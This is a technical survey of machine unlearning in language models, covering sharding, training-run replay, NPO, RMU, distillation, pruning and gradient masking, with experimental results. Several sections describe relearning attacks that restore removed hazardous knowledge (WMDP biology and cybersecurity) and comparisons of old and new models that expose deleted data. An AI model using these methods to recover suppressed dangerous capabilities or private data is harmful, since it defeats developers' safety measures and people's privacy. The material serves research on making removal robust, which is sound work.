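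Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by training one base model on public data and sharding only the later training. When Bourtoule and colleagues did this with an image model and ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This could also work for the supervised fine-tuning of a language model, but it would not reduce the computation needed to delete anything from the pretraining data.

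### Removable modules

A developer can also divide the data by owner or subject. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built *FlexOlmo*, a language model with a separate module, called an expert, for each of several datasets. In such a model, a router selects which experts process each token. Normally the experts and the router learn together from all the data, so every example can affect all of them.

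In FlexOlmo, each data owner starts from a copy of the same public model and trains a new expert alongside it. The public part stays frozen, so experts trained separately all learn to work with the same model. Each owner also trains one row of the router's table, which the router uses to identify text that suits the expert. The developer then joins the experts and rows into one model. To withdraw a dataset, the developer removes its expert and row, without retraining. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

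The FlexOlmo researchers tested how much performance is lost when models are trained separately, using public text and three other datasets covering mathematics, code and education. The public model alone averaged 36.9. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models, which is close to what SISA does, gave 43.4, and FlexOlmo reached 47.8. A model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5, but used about twice the computation. With equal computation and half the data, joint training scored 46.3.

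FlexOlmo therefore recovers much of what separate training loses, but it makes withdrawal easy only for whole datasets. Deleting one article from a newspaper's dataset means retraining the newspaper's expert on the rest. Removing the expert entirely still leaves any copies of the newspaper's articles in the public data. The score of 47.8 also includes an optional step that tunes the whole router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. Without that step, the score was 46.7. A strict deletion would probably have to repeat the step, because the private data influenced the choice of texts.

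### Replaying the training run

Exact deletion is also possible without dividing the model, if the developer keeps detailed enough records. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and when the weights changed. To delete an example, the method reloads a checkpoint from before the model first used that example. It then repeats the rest of the run, replacing each occurrence of the example with a zero-weight dummy so that the other examples keep their positions.

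For a model with 2.8 billion weights and a random deletion of 5% of the examples, the result matched a separate reference run in every bit. This is stricter than SISA's guarantee, which concerns the range of models that training might produce. But the match is exact only if the clean run is defined as one that keeps the gaps left by the deleted examples. Closing those gaps would put the remaining examples in different batches and produce an equally clean model with slightly different weights.

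The method needs the records, a suitable checkpoint and the same hardware and software, so it can't help with a model trained without these preparations. It may also save little time. If a single deleted example is equally likely to appear anywhere in a run that uses each example once, the developer has to replay half the run on average. If forty deleted essays are scattered at random, the first appears on average 1/41 of the way through, so the developer has to repeat about 98% of the run.

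### When one shard teaches another

Distillation can give a shard's model some of the knowledge it misses by training only on its own shard. In *IDSISA* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026), when a deletion forces one shard's model to retrain, the models of the unaffected shards act as its teachers. The retrained model learns from its shard's remaining data and from the probabilities its teachers output.

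This allows data in one shard to influence the others, which SISA had prevented. Suppose shard 1 helps to teach shard 2, and the essayist later asks for an essay in shard 1 to be deleted. Retraining shard 1 is no longer enough, because shard 2 learned from a model trained on the essay. If shard 2 has since taught shard 3, the essay may have influenced that shard too. The remedy is to record which shards have taught which, then retrain the shard with the deleted data and every shard it taught, directly or indirectly, using only unaffected shards as teachers. In the worst case, this means retraining every shard.

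The gains so far are small. On a set of photographs in ten categories, accuracy on the categories the system was meant to keep was 84.7%, compared with 83.2% for SISA. With 100 categories, both methods reached only about 21%, because each of the ten shards had only about 50 pictures per category. Deeraj S K and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They also use "exact" in a narrower sense than Bourtoule and colleagues, to mean that the deleted data plays no part in producing the final weights. The result can still differ from ordinary retraining because of the teachers' influence.

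### Certified removal

Some methods accept a small, measured difference from the clean model in return for speed. *Certified removal* means that a mathematical proof limits this difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, define it by comparing the chances that unlearning and clean training will produce a model in any given set S:

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[clean model in S] + ζ

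The same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and ζ are both zero, the chances are identical and the unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0, if clean training produces a kind of model 20% of the time, unlearning must produce it between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time.

One way to achieve this is to correct the weights in a single step, calculated much like an influence function, and hide the remaining error with random noise. Suppose the correction leaves one weight 0.01 away from the value it would have after retraining without the data. If both correction and retraining add Laplace noise with a scale of 0.1, then no value of that weight is more than e^0.1 (about 1.1) times as likely after one as after the other. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a less accurate model.

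Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this technique suits simple models, where the error after one step has a known limit. Newer methods for neural networks fine-tune on the retain set with added noise. Such a certificate depends on the method and its assumptions, so an assessor cannot confirm it just by prompting the finished model.

### Comparing the model before and after

Deletion can expose the data it removes. Take the five numbers used earlier to explain influence functions: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. Their mean is 10, and after the deletion of 30 it is 5. The new mean contains no trace of the deleted number. But anyone who knows both means, and how many numbers went into each, can calculate it:

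5 × 10 − 4 × 5 = 30

The same can happen with language models. Someone who has kept the old version could give both versions a list of possible sentences, such as a woman's name followed by different addresses, and look for the one whose probability fell most. Two full training runs with different random seeds also differ by chance, which partly hides the effect of the deletion. Retraining a single shard or replaying the original run changes the model less for unrelated reasons, so these methods, which take less computation, may make the deleted data easier to spot.

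Certified removal does not rule this out, because its definition compares the unlearned model only with one trained without the deleted data and does not cover an observer who also has the old model. Deleting many people's data at once makes it harder to tell whose data caused a change. The simplest protection is to keep the old model private, which is possible only if nobody outside the company has a copy.

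### What perfect deletion leaves

Sharding shows why deletion is a poor way to remove a common value. A random twentieth of a large collection of text will contain few of its rare facts but roughly the same balance of opinion on banning cars, so each of the 20 models will probably learn about the same leaning. Deleting the forty essays and retraining the 17 or so models that learned from them would hardly change that leaning.

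Retraining also doesn't change earlier copies of the model, which still carry the influence of the essays. A developer can replace the version on its own servers, but once the weights are available for download, it cannot recall every copy.

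## Training a finished model to forget

Sharding and replay only help developers who prepared for deletion before training. For a model that already exists, most methods continue the training with a different loss. This loss usually has two parts:

L = L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

The first part falls as the model loses the content of the forget set, and the second falls as the model gets better at predicting the retain set. The number λ sets the balance between them. The retain part is often the ordinary next-token loss, so the methods differ mainly in the forget part.

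### Gradient ascent

The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, so training lowers ln p instead of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Adding a retain term gives *gradient difference*.

Ordinary training weakens its own updates as the model learns, but gradient ascent doesn't weaken them as the model forgets. When a model learns "Cities should ban cars", each step pushes up the score of "cars" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so the push shrinks as the model learns the sentence. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the push, so it grows as the model forgets. The value of 1 − p is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it stays close to 1 however far p falls. Training on a sentence the model has already forgotten therefore keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength, and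 the model needs those weights for everything else it does.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse. They had a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model unlearn two of TOFU's 200 authors. With gradient ascent, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply, even with a retain term. Models treated this way tend to repeat words or write gibberish. A developer could stop at the peak, but the researchers found no pattern that predicts when it comes.

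### How NPO slows itself down

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a version of DPO that treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer and has no preferred one. Its forget loss is

(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the current model's probability for the whole answer, p₀ is the original model's, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

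w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO's update is as large as gradient ascent's. As the answer becomes less likely, w shrinks.

| p compared with p₀ | Push with β = 1 | Push with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One thousandth | 0.002 | 0.67 |

A long answer reaches the bottom row quickly because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 50-token answer becomes a thousand times less likely when each token's probability falls by about 13%. A smaller β weakens the brake, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

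"Negative Preference Optimization" (NPO) counted forgetting on TOFU as meaningful if forget quality was above 0.05. When the model had to forget 20 authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed this threshold while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With a heavier retain term, it could forget 180 of TOFU's 200 authors.

The retain term also improved forgetting. Forget quality rose as the researchers increased the term's weight from 0 to 2, but was lower at a weight of 5. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the fact, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a clean model would.

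However, NPO slows down as the model moves away from the original, without any information about what probabilities a clean model would give. This explains how Kaleem's NPO models could give forgotten birthplaces far lower probabilities than a clean model did.

### Maximum entropy

*Maximum entropy* trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability on the forget set, which gives training a definite end point. The training loss is the KL divergence from that even distribution. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the method on a small model that had learned English and Korean and was meant to forget Korean. The model used the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, so an even guess has a loss of about 12.5 on any text. Maximum entropy raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4. Gradient difference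 raised it to 35.1, which means that the model treated the correct tokens as almost impossible.

Maximum entropy also harmed the model's English slightly less. But it produces an even distribution, whereas a clean model asked where a stranger was born would still give the name of a city a higher probability than a comma. An assessor who can see the probabilities may therefore notice that someone has tampered with the model.

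### Scrambling internal representations

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) acts on the model's activations instead of its predictions. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss in this form, with λ for the weight of the retain term:

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + λ · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at one chosen layer, and h₀ for the original model's activations at the same layer. The procedure has four steps:

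1. Draw a random direction u and choose a number c for the size of the target.
2. Run text from the forget set through the model and measure how far its activations are from c·u.
3. Run text from the retain set through both models and measure how far the activations have moved from the original ones.
4. Change the weights of a few layers to reduce the sum, and repeat from step 2 with the same u.

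Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for every text on the forbidden subject. The right c depends on how large the model's activations normally are, so a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets the target's size from the original activations.

Keeping u fixed matters. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a similar method on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. With a fixed random vector, a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The model failed to unlearn when the vector changed at every step, because the steps conflicted and cancelled out.

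### Choosing the data and the stopping point

All these methods leave three decisions to the developer, and tests can reveal when one of them was wrong.

| Decision | Mistake | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Too few wordings of the content | Reworded questions still bring the answer |
| Forget set | Too much ordinary text | Common words become unlikely in unrelated text |
| Retain set | Neighbouring subjects missing | Accuracy falls on those subjects |
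| Retain set | Different format from the forget set | The training loss is low, but the model still passes tests of the knowledge |
| Stopping point | Too early | Direct questions still bring the answer |
| Stopping point | Too late | Gibberish, or worse predictions of ordinary text |

If the forget set is the forty essays on car bans, most of its tokens are words like "the", "street" and "because". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of all of them. Qiu and colleagues say such irrelevant tokens are a common reason simple methods damage a model. They report that some researchers train only on the key tokens or give each token its own weight.

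NPO has this problem too. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that should forget that John Doe is a carpenter but still be able to write "carpenter" elsewhere. They looked at words from the forget set that also appeared in Wikipedia articles. After NPO, the probability of these words in the articles was 0.12 lower on average than in a clean model, and for some it fell from nearly 1 to 0.

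Lee and colleagues ran into the format problem when they tried to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Their forget and retain texts differed in many ways besides subject, and they suspect that the model learned to respond to those differences, so it could reach a low loss without losing the knowledge. They solved this by having a language model turn both collections into the same kind of questions and answers.

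The last decision can be delicate. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used gradient difference to make a model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Every run had ten steps, and only the learning rate differed.

| Learning rate | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 0.000007 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
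| 0.000008 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.00002 | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 80.3% | 28.0% |

In the last row, a higher rate unexpectedly caused less damage and less forgetting, so a developer has to test several settings. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) stop training when the model's loss on Wikipedia text has risen by a set amount, which they choose separately for each method.

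### A perfect imitation that still remembers

Even a developer who does all of this correctly may only have suppressed the content. Lee and colleagues tested the best possible case, in which a model learns to behave exactly like one that was never trained on the content.

They trained small models from scratch to have real clean models for comparison. In the language experiment, the original model had 100 million weights and learned from 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, while the clean model saw only the English. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model had 300 million weights and learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with English text. The clean model saw more English text in place of the multiplication and division.

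The researchers then trained the original model to reproduce the clean model's token probabilities on both the forget data and the rest. They trained a second student the same way, starting from random weights. Both students matched the clean model almost perfectly. The researchers then tested relearning by training all three models for 500 steps on Korean, or on multiplication and division. They repeated the test with ten learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery.

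The student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the clean model learned it, while the student that started from random weights took about as long as the clean model. The arithmetic experiment gave the same result, and the pattern held at every learning rate.

This is a problem for any definition of unlearning based on outputs alone, including the one in *SoK*. The first student met that definition almost perfectly on the text the researchers used, but its weights still held the skill.

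### Why new weights matter

A model with only two weights can illustrate how this happens. Its output is g × s, where s stands for a skill and g for a gate that lets the skill through. In the original model s is 5 and g is 1, so the output is 5. A developer trains the output down to 0 in small steps. Each step changes g in proportion to s, and s in proportion to g, so the gate changes much faster than the skill. Training ends with g at 0 and s at about 4.9.

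The output now exactly matches that of a model without the skill. Because the loss and gradient are both zero, more training of this kind would never reduce s from 4.9. If someone trains the output back towards 5, the large s makes the gate open quickly. In a fresh model where both weights are 0.1, the same first training step raises the output only about 1/1,200 as much.

The same thing can happen in real networks, though they are far more complicated. Fine-tuning changes whatever lowers the loss fastest and stops once the outputs are right. A student with random weights starts without the hidden skill and learns only from outputs that don't show it.

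### Unlearning followed by distillation

A developer who already had a clean model would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced the clean model with an ordinary unlearned one. They applied gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to the original model, then distilled the result into a student with random initial weights. They distilled on the original training text without sorting it, because the teacher's probabilities no longer reflected the unwanted skill.

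The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some came close to the clean model. How well a student resisted depended partly on the quality of its teacher. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, while the maximum-entropy teacher kept 80% accuracy and got 1.3% right. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant than the maximum-entropy teacher's.

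Training a student from random weights takes about as much computation as training the original model. To reduce this, the researchers developed a method called UNDO, for "unlearn, noise, distil on outputs". It starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ(student) = (1 − α) · θ(unlearned) + α · β · N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. If α and β are both 1, the copy starts from scratch. The unlearned model then teaches the damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained skills or has gone through the whole training set once.

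More damage made the forgetting last longer, but the repair also took longer. In the language experiment, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the data, whereas filtering requires a label for every training document.

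The saving is useful, but even if it carried over to the largest Olmo 3, distilling the base model would take four to five weeks.

UNDO worked less well on a published model. Lee and colleagues used it to remove the dangerous knowledge tested by WMDP from the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning, but with α = 0.25 the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6 it fell to 25%, which is no better than guessing. Other methods offered a similar balance between lasting forgetting and general ability. The researchers blame a lack of training, since they repaired the model with only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number Google used to build it. A large developer could do more, but these experiments don't show that the method works at that scale.

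Subliminal learning is a further risk, since a student made from a damaged copy of its teacher still shares some of the teacher's weights.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Other researchers have tried to make forgetting last without building a new model. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, include a simulated attacker in the training:

minimise over θ: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(forget)(θ + δ) ] + λ · L(retain)(θ)

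The attacker may change the weights by any δ up to size ρ and picks the change that undoes the most forgetting. The developer looks for weights at which even this change undoes little. Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so at each step the method moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the weights as they were before the move. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older technique, uses the same procedure to help models generalise.

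Fan and colleagues tested NPO with and without SAM on the biology part of WMDP. After either version, a 7-billion-weight model got 26% of the questions right. One pass over 20 examples from the forget set raised this to 43% for plain NPO but only 30% with SAM. After 60 examples, the model scored 63% with plain NPO and 55% with SAM, so SAM delayed the recovery more than it prevented it. The researchers set ρ to 0.01, and found that 0.001 gave little protection while 0.1 interfered with the forgetting.

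A longer attack can remove the benefit completely. Xiao and colleagues used NPO with SAM to make a model forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, then retrained it for 100 passes over four fifths of the forget set. Its accuracy on the remaining fifth rose from 27.7% to 57.7%, about the same as the original model's 57.6%.

### Minor-component unlearning

Xiao and colleagues based their own method, published in May 2026, on a study of which changes relearning reverses. They ran the forget set through a Llama model with 8 billion weights and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning had mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed over 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

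They explain this with an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ²:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)

If k·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, where k is a constant, σ² is the variance along that direction and T is the number of relearning steps, relearning reverses 95% of the change there. The same number of steps reverses 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

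*Minor-component unlearning* therefore subtracts the average activation direction and the strongest principal components from the activations before computing the forget loss. This shifts the forgetting into the minor directions. The researchers added this step to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers as different from the originals as possible. They also combined it with CIR, an older filter that removes the dominant directions from each gradient. The table shows accuracy after the 100-pass attack, measured as the average probability the model gave to the correct option. Guessing would give 25%.

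| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| With minor components | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| With CIR and minor components | 31.6% | 26.4% |

The best result is the 26.4% accuracy on biology, which is close to guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. On its own, the new method lowered accuracy after the attack by only 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points in these tests, and on cybersecurity, CIR worked better with SAM than with the new method.

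The combination also withstood an attack that trained the unlearned model to copy the original model's activations. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge returns when someone uses prompts designed to recover it or stores the model's weights at lower precision.

### Partial model collapse

NPO and gradient ascent need the text that the model should forget, which is awkward if it is someone's private data. Scholten and colleagues avoid this by using a known defect of language models. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output gradually loses information, an effect called model collapse. Their method, *partial model collapse*, causes it only for chosen questions. In each round:

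1. The model writes several answers to a question from the forget set.
2. A scoring rule favours answers that share little wording with the model's original answer, and the program picks one accordingly.
3. The model trains on the chosen answer, and on the retain set as usual.

Suppose a model gives its original answer 90% of the time. The chance of at least one different answer in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the program always picks a different answer when there is one, and the model learns the new proportions perfectly, it will give different answers 41% of the time in the next round, 93% in the round after that, and then almost always. The method would fail on a model that never varied its answer, but the researchers did not run into this problem.

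The researchers had three models, with up to 12 billion weights, forget 20 TOFU authors. Partial model collapse gave the best balance of forgetting and retained ability on all three. It also leaked less than the other methods when the researchers drew 100 answers to each question, and it withstood a second test in which the answer had to begin with "The answer is:". A model trained to say "I don't know" also did well on the first test but often revealed the facts on the second. Partial model collapse also avoided the telltale low probabilities that NPO leaves on correct answers, because it never trains against those answers.

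Some models gave new answers that politely stated no information was available, while others invented facts or wrote gibberish, because the scoring rule only rewarded answers for being different. The researchers suggest adding a reward for sensible answers.

Scholten and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so the weights may still hold the facts. Lee and colleagues' experiment gives reason to suspect this, since it showed how much can remain after fine-tuning has corrected the outputs. But one observation suggests the facts may be gone. When the models collapsed, they lost much of their general ability and then quickly regained it, which Scholten and colleagues take as a sign that the weights may have moved to a quite different solution.

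## Pruning the weights that hold unwanted knowledge

Fine-tuning changes whichever weights lower the loss fastest. With *pruning*, a developer chooses weights or whole neurons and sets them to zero, without further training. Engineers usually prune a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run, so they cut the parts that contribute least. To make a model forget a subject, a developer has to find neurons that contribute a lot to that subject and little to anything else.

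### Selective pruning

A neuron in a model's feed-forward layers computes one number, its activation, from the text so far. It multiplies this number by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running set of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. If all of a neuron's weights are zero, it adds nothing to the stream.

*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) introduced *selective pruning*, which ranks neurons by their importance for an unwanted skill relative to their importance for everything else. With activity as the measure of importance, the procedure is:

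1. Run the forget set through the model and record each neuron's average activation, ignoring its sign.
2. Do the same with the retain set.
3. Divide the first figure by the second.
4. Set the neurons with the highest ratios to zero, a small share at a time.
5. Test the model on both sets after each cut, and stop when the skill is gone or the damage passes a limit chosen beforehand.

Suppose a developer wants to remove Spanish from a bilingual model, and three of its neurons have these activations:

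| Neuron | Spanish text | English text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Neuron B is the most active on Spanish, but cutting it would probably damage the model's English too. The ratio ranks A first and B last, so C ranks above B even though C is so inactive that cutting it may change very little. Activity is only a rough guide to what a neuron does, which is why the last step matters. DEPN, another pruning method, scores neurons by a gradient computed on private text instead of by their activity.

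*Dissecting Language Models* found that neurons in both the feed-forward and attention layers are specialised, so some matter much more than others for a given task. Its pruning method needs little data or computation. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) lists this method with DEPN among the alternatives to fine-tuning, which needs more computation as models grow.

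### How pruned knowledge returns

Pruning can miss part of the knowledge. If 100 neurons each contribute a little to the model's Spanish and the developer prunes 60, later training only has to strengthen the other 40 to restore the language. Lo and colleagues found in 2024 that pruned concepts can also return in other neurons after further training.

Gradients help explain why pruned knowledge can return in other neurons. A training step changes a neuron's output weights in proportion to its activation, and its input weights in proportion to its output weights. If pruning sets all of these weights to zero, the neuron usually gets no gradient and its weights stay at zero. Other neurons still get gradients, and pruning doesn't prevent them from learning Spanish again. Developers should therefore test for relearning after pruning, as after any other unlearning method.

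### The dispute over what neurons represent

Pruning works best if each neuron has one function. For years most researchers doubted that neurons work this way, because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons.

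Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network could space the concepts 120 degrees apart, with sailing at (1, 0), chess at (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking at (−0.5, −0.87). Pruning the second neuron to remove chess would put both chess and cooking at (−0.5, 0). The model could no longer tell them apart, and half of the chess signal would remain. If networks work like this, pruning will damage unrelated subjects and leave traces of the one it was meant to remove.

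In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job.

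The reaction was divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap supported part of Cammarata's case with work done at Anthropic. They looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

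In one of their examples, a neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the neuron has one clear function, a developer who cut it to remove knowledge of hacking would also weaken the model's answer about the Bible, and other neurons would still help the model name the tool. So even if Cammarata is right, pruning can fail, because it needs neurons that serve *only* the unwanted subject. A broad skill such as Spanish probably has more such neurons than a single fact does.

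Pruning may be harder in larger models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that few neurons matter for any one token. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If more neurons contribute to each prediction, a developer may have to find and cut more of them.

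Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the feed-forward neurons. On this view, cutting neurons should cause less collateral damage than erasing directions from the stream. Neurons can also help diagnose whether unlearning worked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to examine models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

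### Selective gradient masking

A developer who controls training can decide in advance where the unwanted knowledge will be stored, instead of searching for the right neurons afterward. *Gradient routing*, introduced in 2024, does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* improves on it with *selective gradient masking* (SGTM).

Before training, the developer reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

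| Training text | While the model reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | The whole model is active | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Reserved weights count as zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | The whole model is active | All weights |

For text on the unwanted subject, the program computes the gradient for every weight as usual, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. Text confidently labelled as harmless trains the model to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

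The original version of gradient routing blocks the gradient earlier, as it passes back through the network. This also changes the gradients of other weights, and some text on the unwanted subject can still alter weights outside the reserved part. When both versions were used to remove biology, the model trained with the original learned so inefficiently that its final losses were about the same as those a model trained on lightly filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training.

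### Why mislabelled text drifts to the reserved part

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Suppose a neuron reserved for Spanish has already learned from labelled text, and its activation on an unlabelled Spanish sentence is 2, while an ordinary neuron's is 0.1. Training can change both neurons, but the update to a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation, so with the same error signal the reserved neuron's output weights move 20 times as far. The reserved part of the model also makes the sentence easier to predict, which leaves a smaller error for the other weights to correct. Researchers call this *absorption*.

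The researchers tested SGTM on a model with 64 million weights, trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, then deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 1% of it unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter would have. The resulting model's English was slightly worse than that of a model trained on data with 99% of the Spanish filtered out, and about as good as that model's had been 80% of the way through training.

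They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the cut, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

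The evidence for absorption itself is less clear. When the researchers gave a trained model unlabelled stories, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did, as the theory predicts. But the ordinary weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone can't explain the low leakage. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did not find such a strong separation in exploratory experiments.

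### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so the labeling errors were realistic. For example, an article on medicine might contain plenty of biology without being labeled as biology.

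They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each result as the amount of computation an ordinary model would need to predict that kind of text equally well, relative to its full training run. The last column shows how much biology text was needed to bring performance on biology back to the ordinary model's level.

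| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | about 94% | 92 million tokens |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million tokens |

SGTM removed the most knowledge of biology and kept much more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter. It lost the benefit of about 6% of the computation spent on general knowledge. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they trained on more general text in place of what the filter removed.

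The retraining figures are the strongest evidence that the cut removed knowledge. SGTM lasted 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 for RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations. The 92 million tokens amount to about two thirds of all the biology in the original training data. Part of this resistance may reflect SGTM's slightly worse general ability. Compared with filtered models stopped early at a similar level of general knowledge, SGTM lasted about as long as the weakly filtered one. It also regained biology faster at first, which suggests that the cut removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

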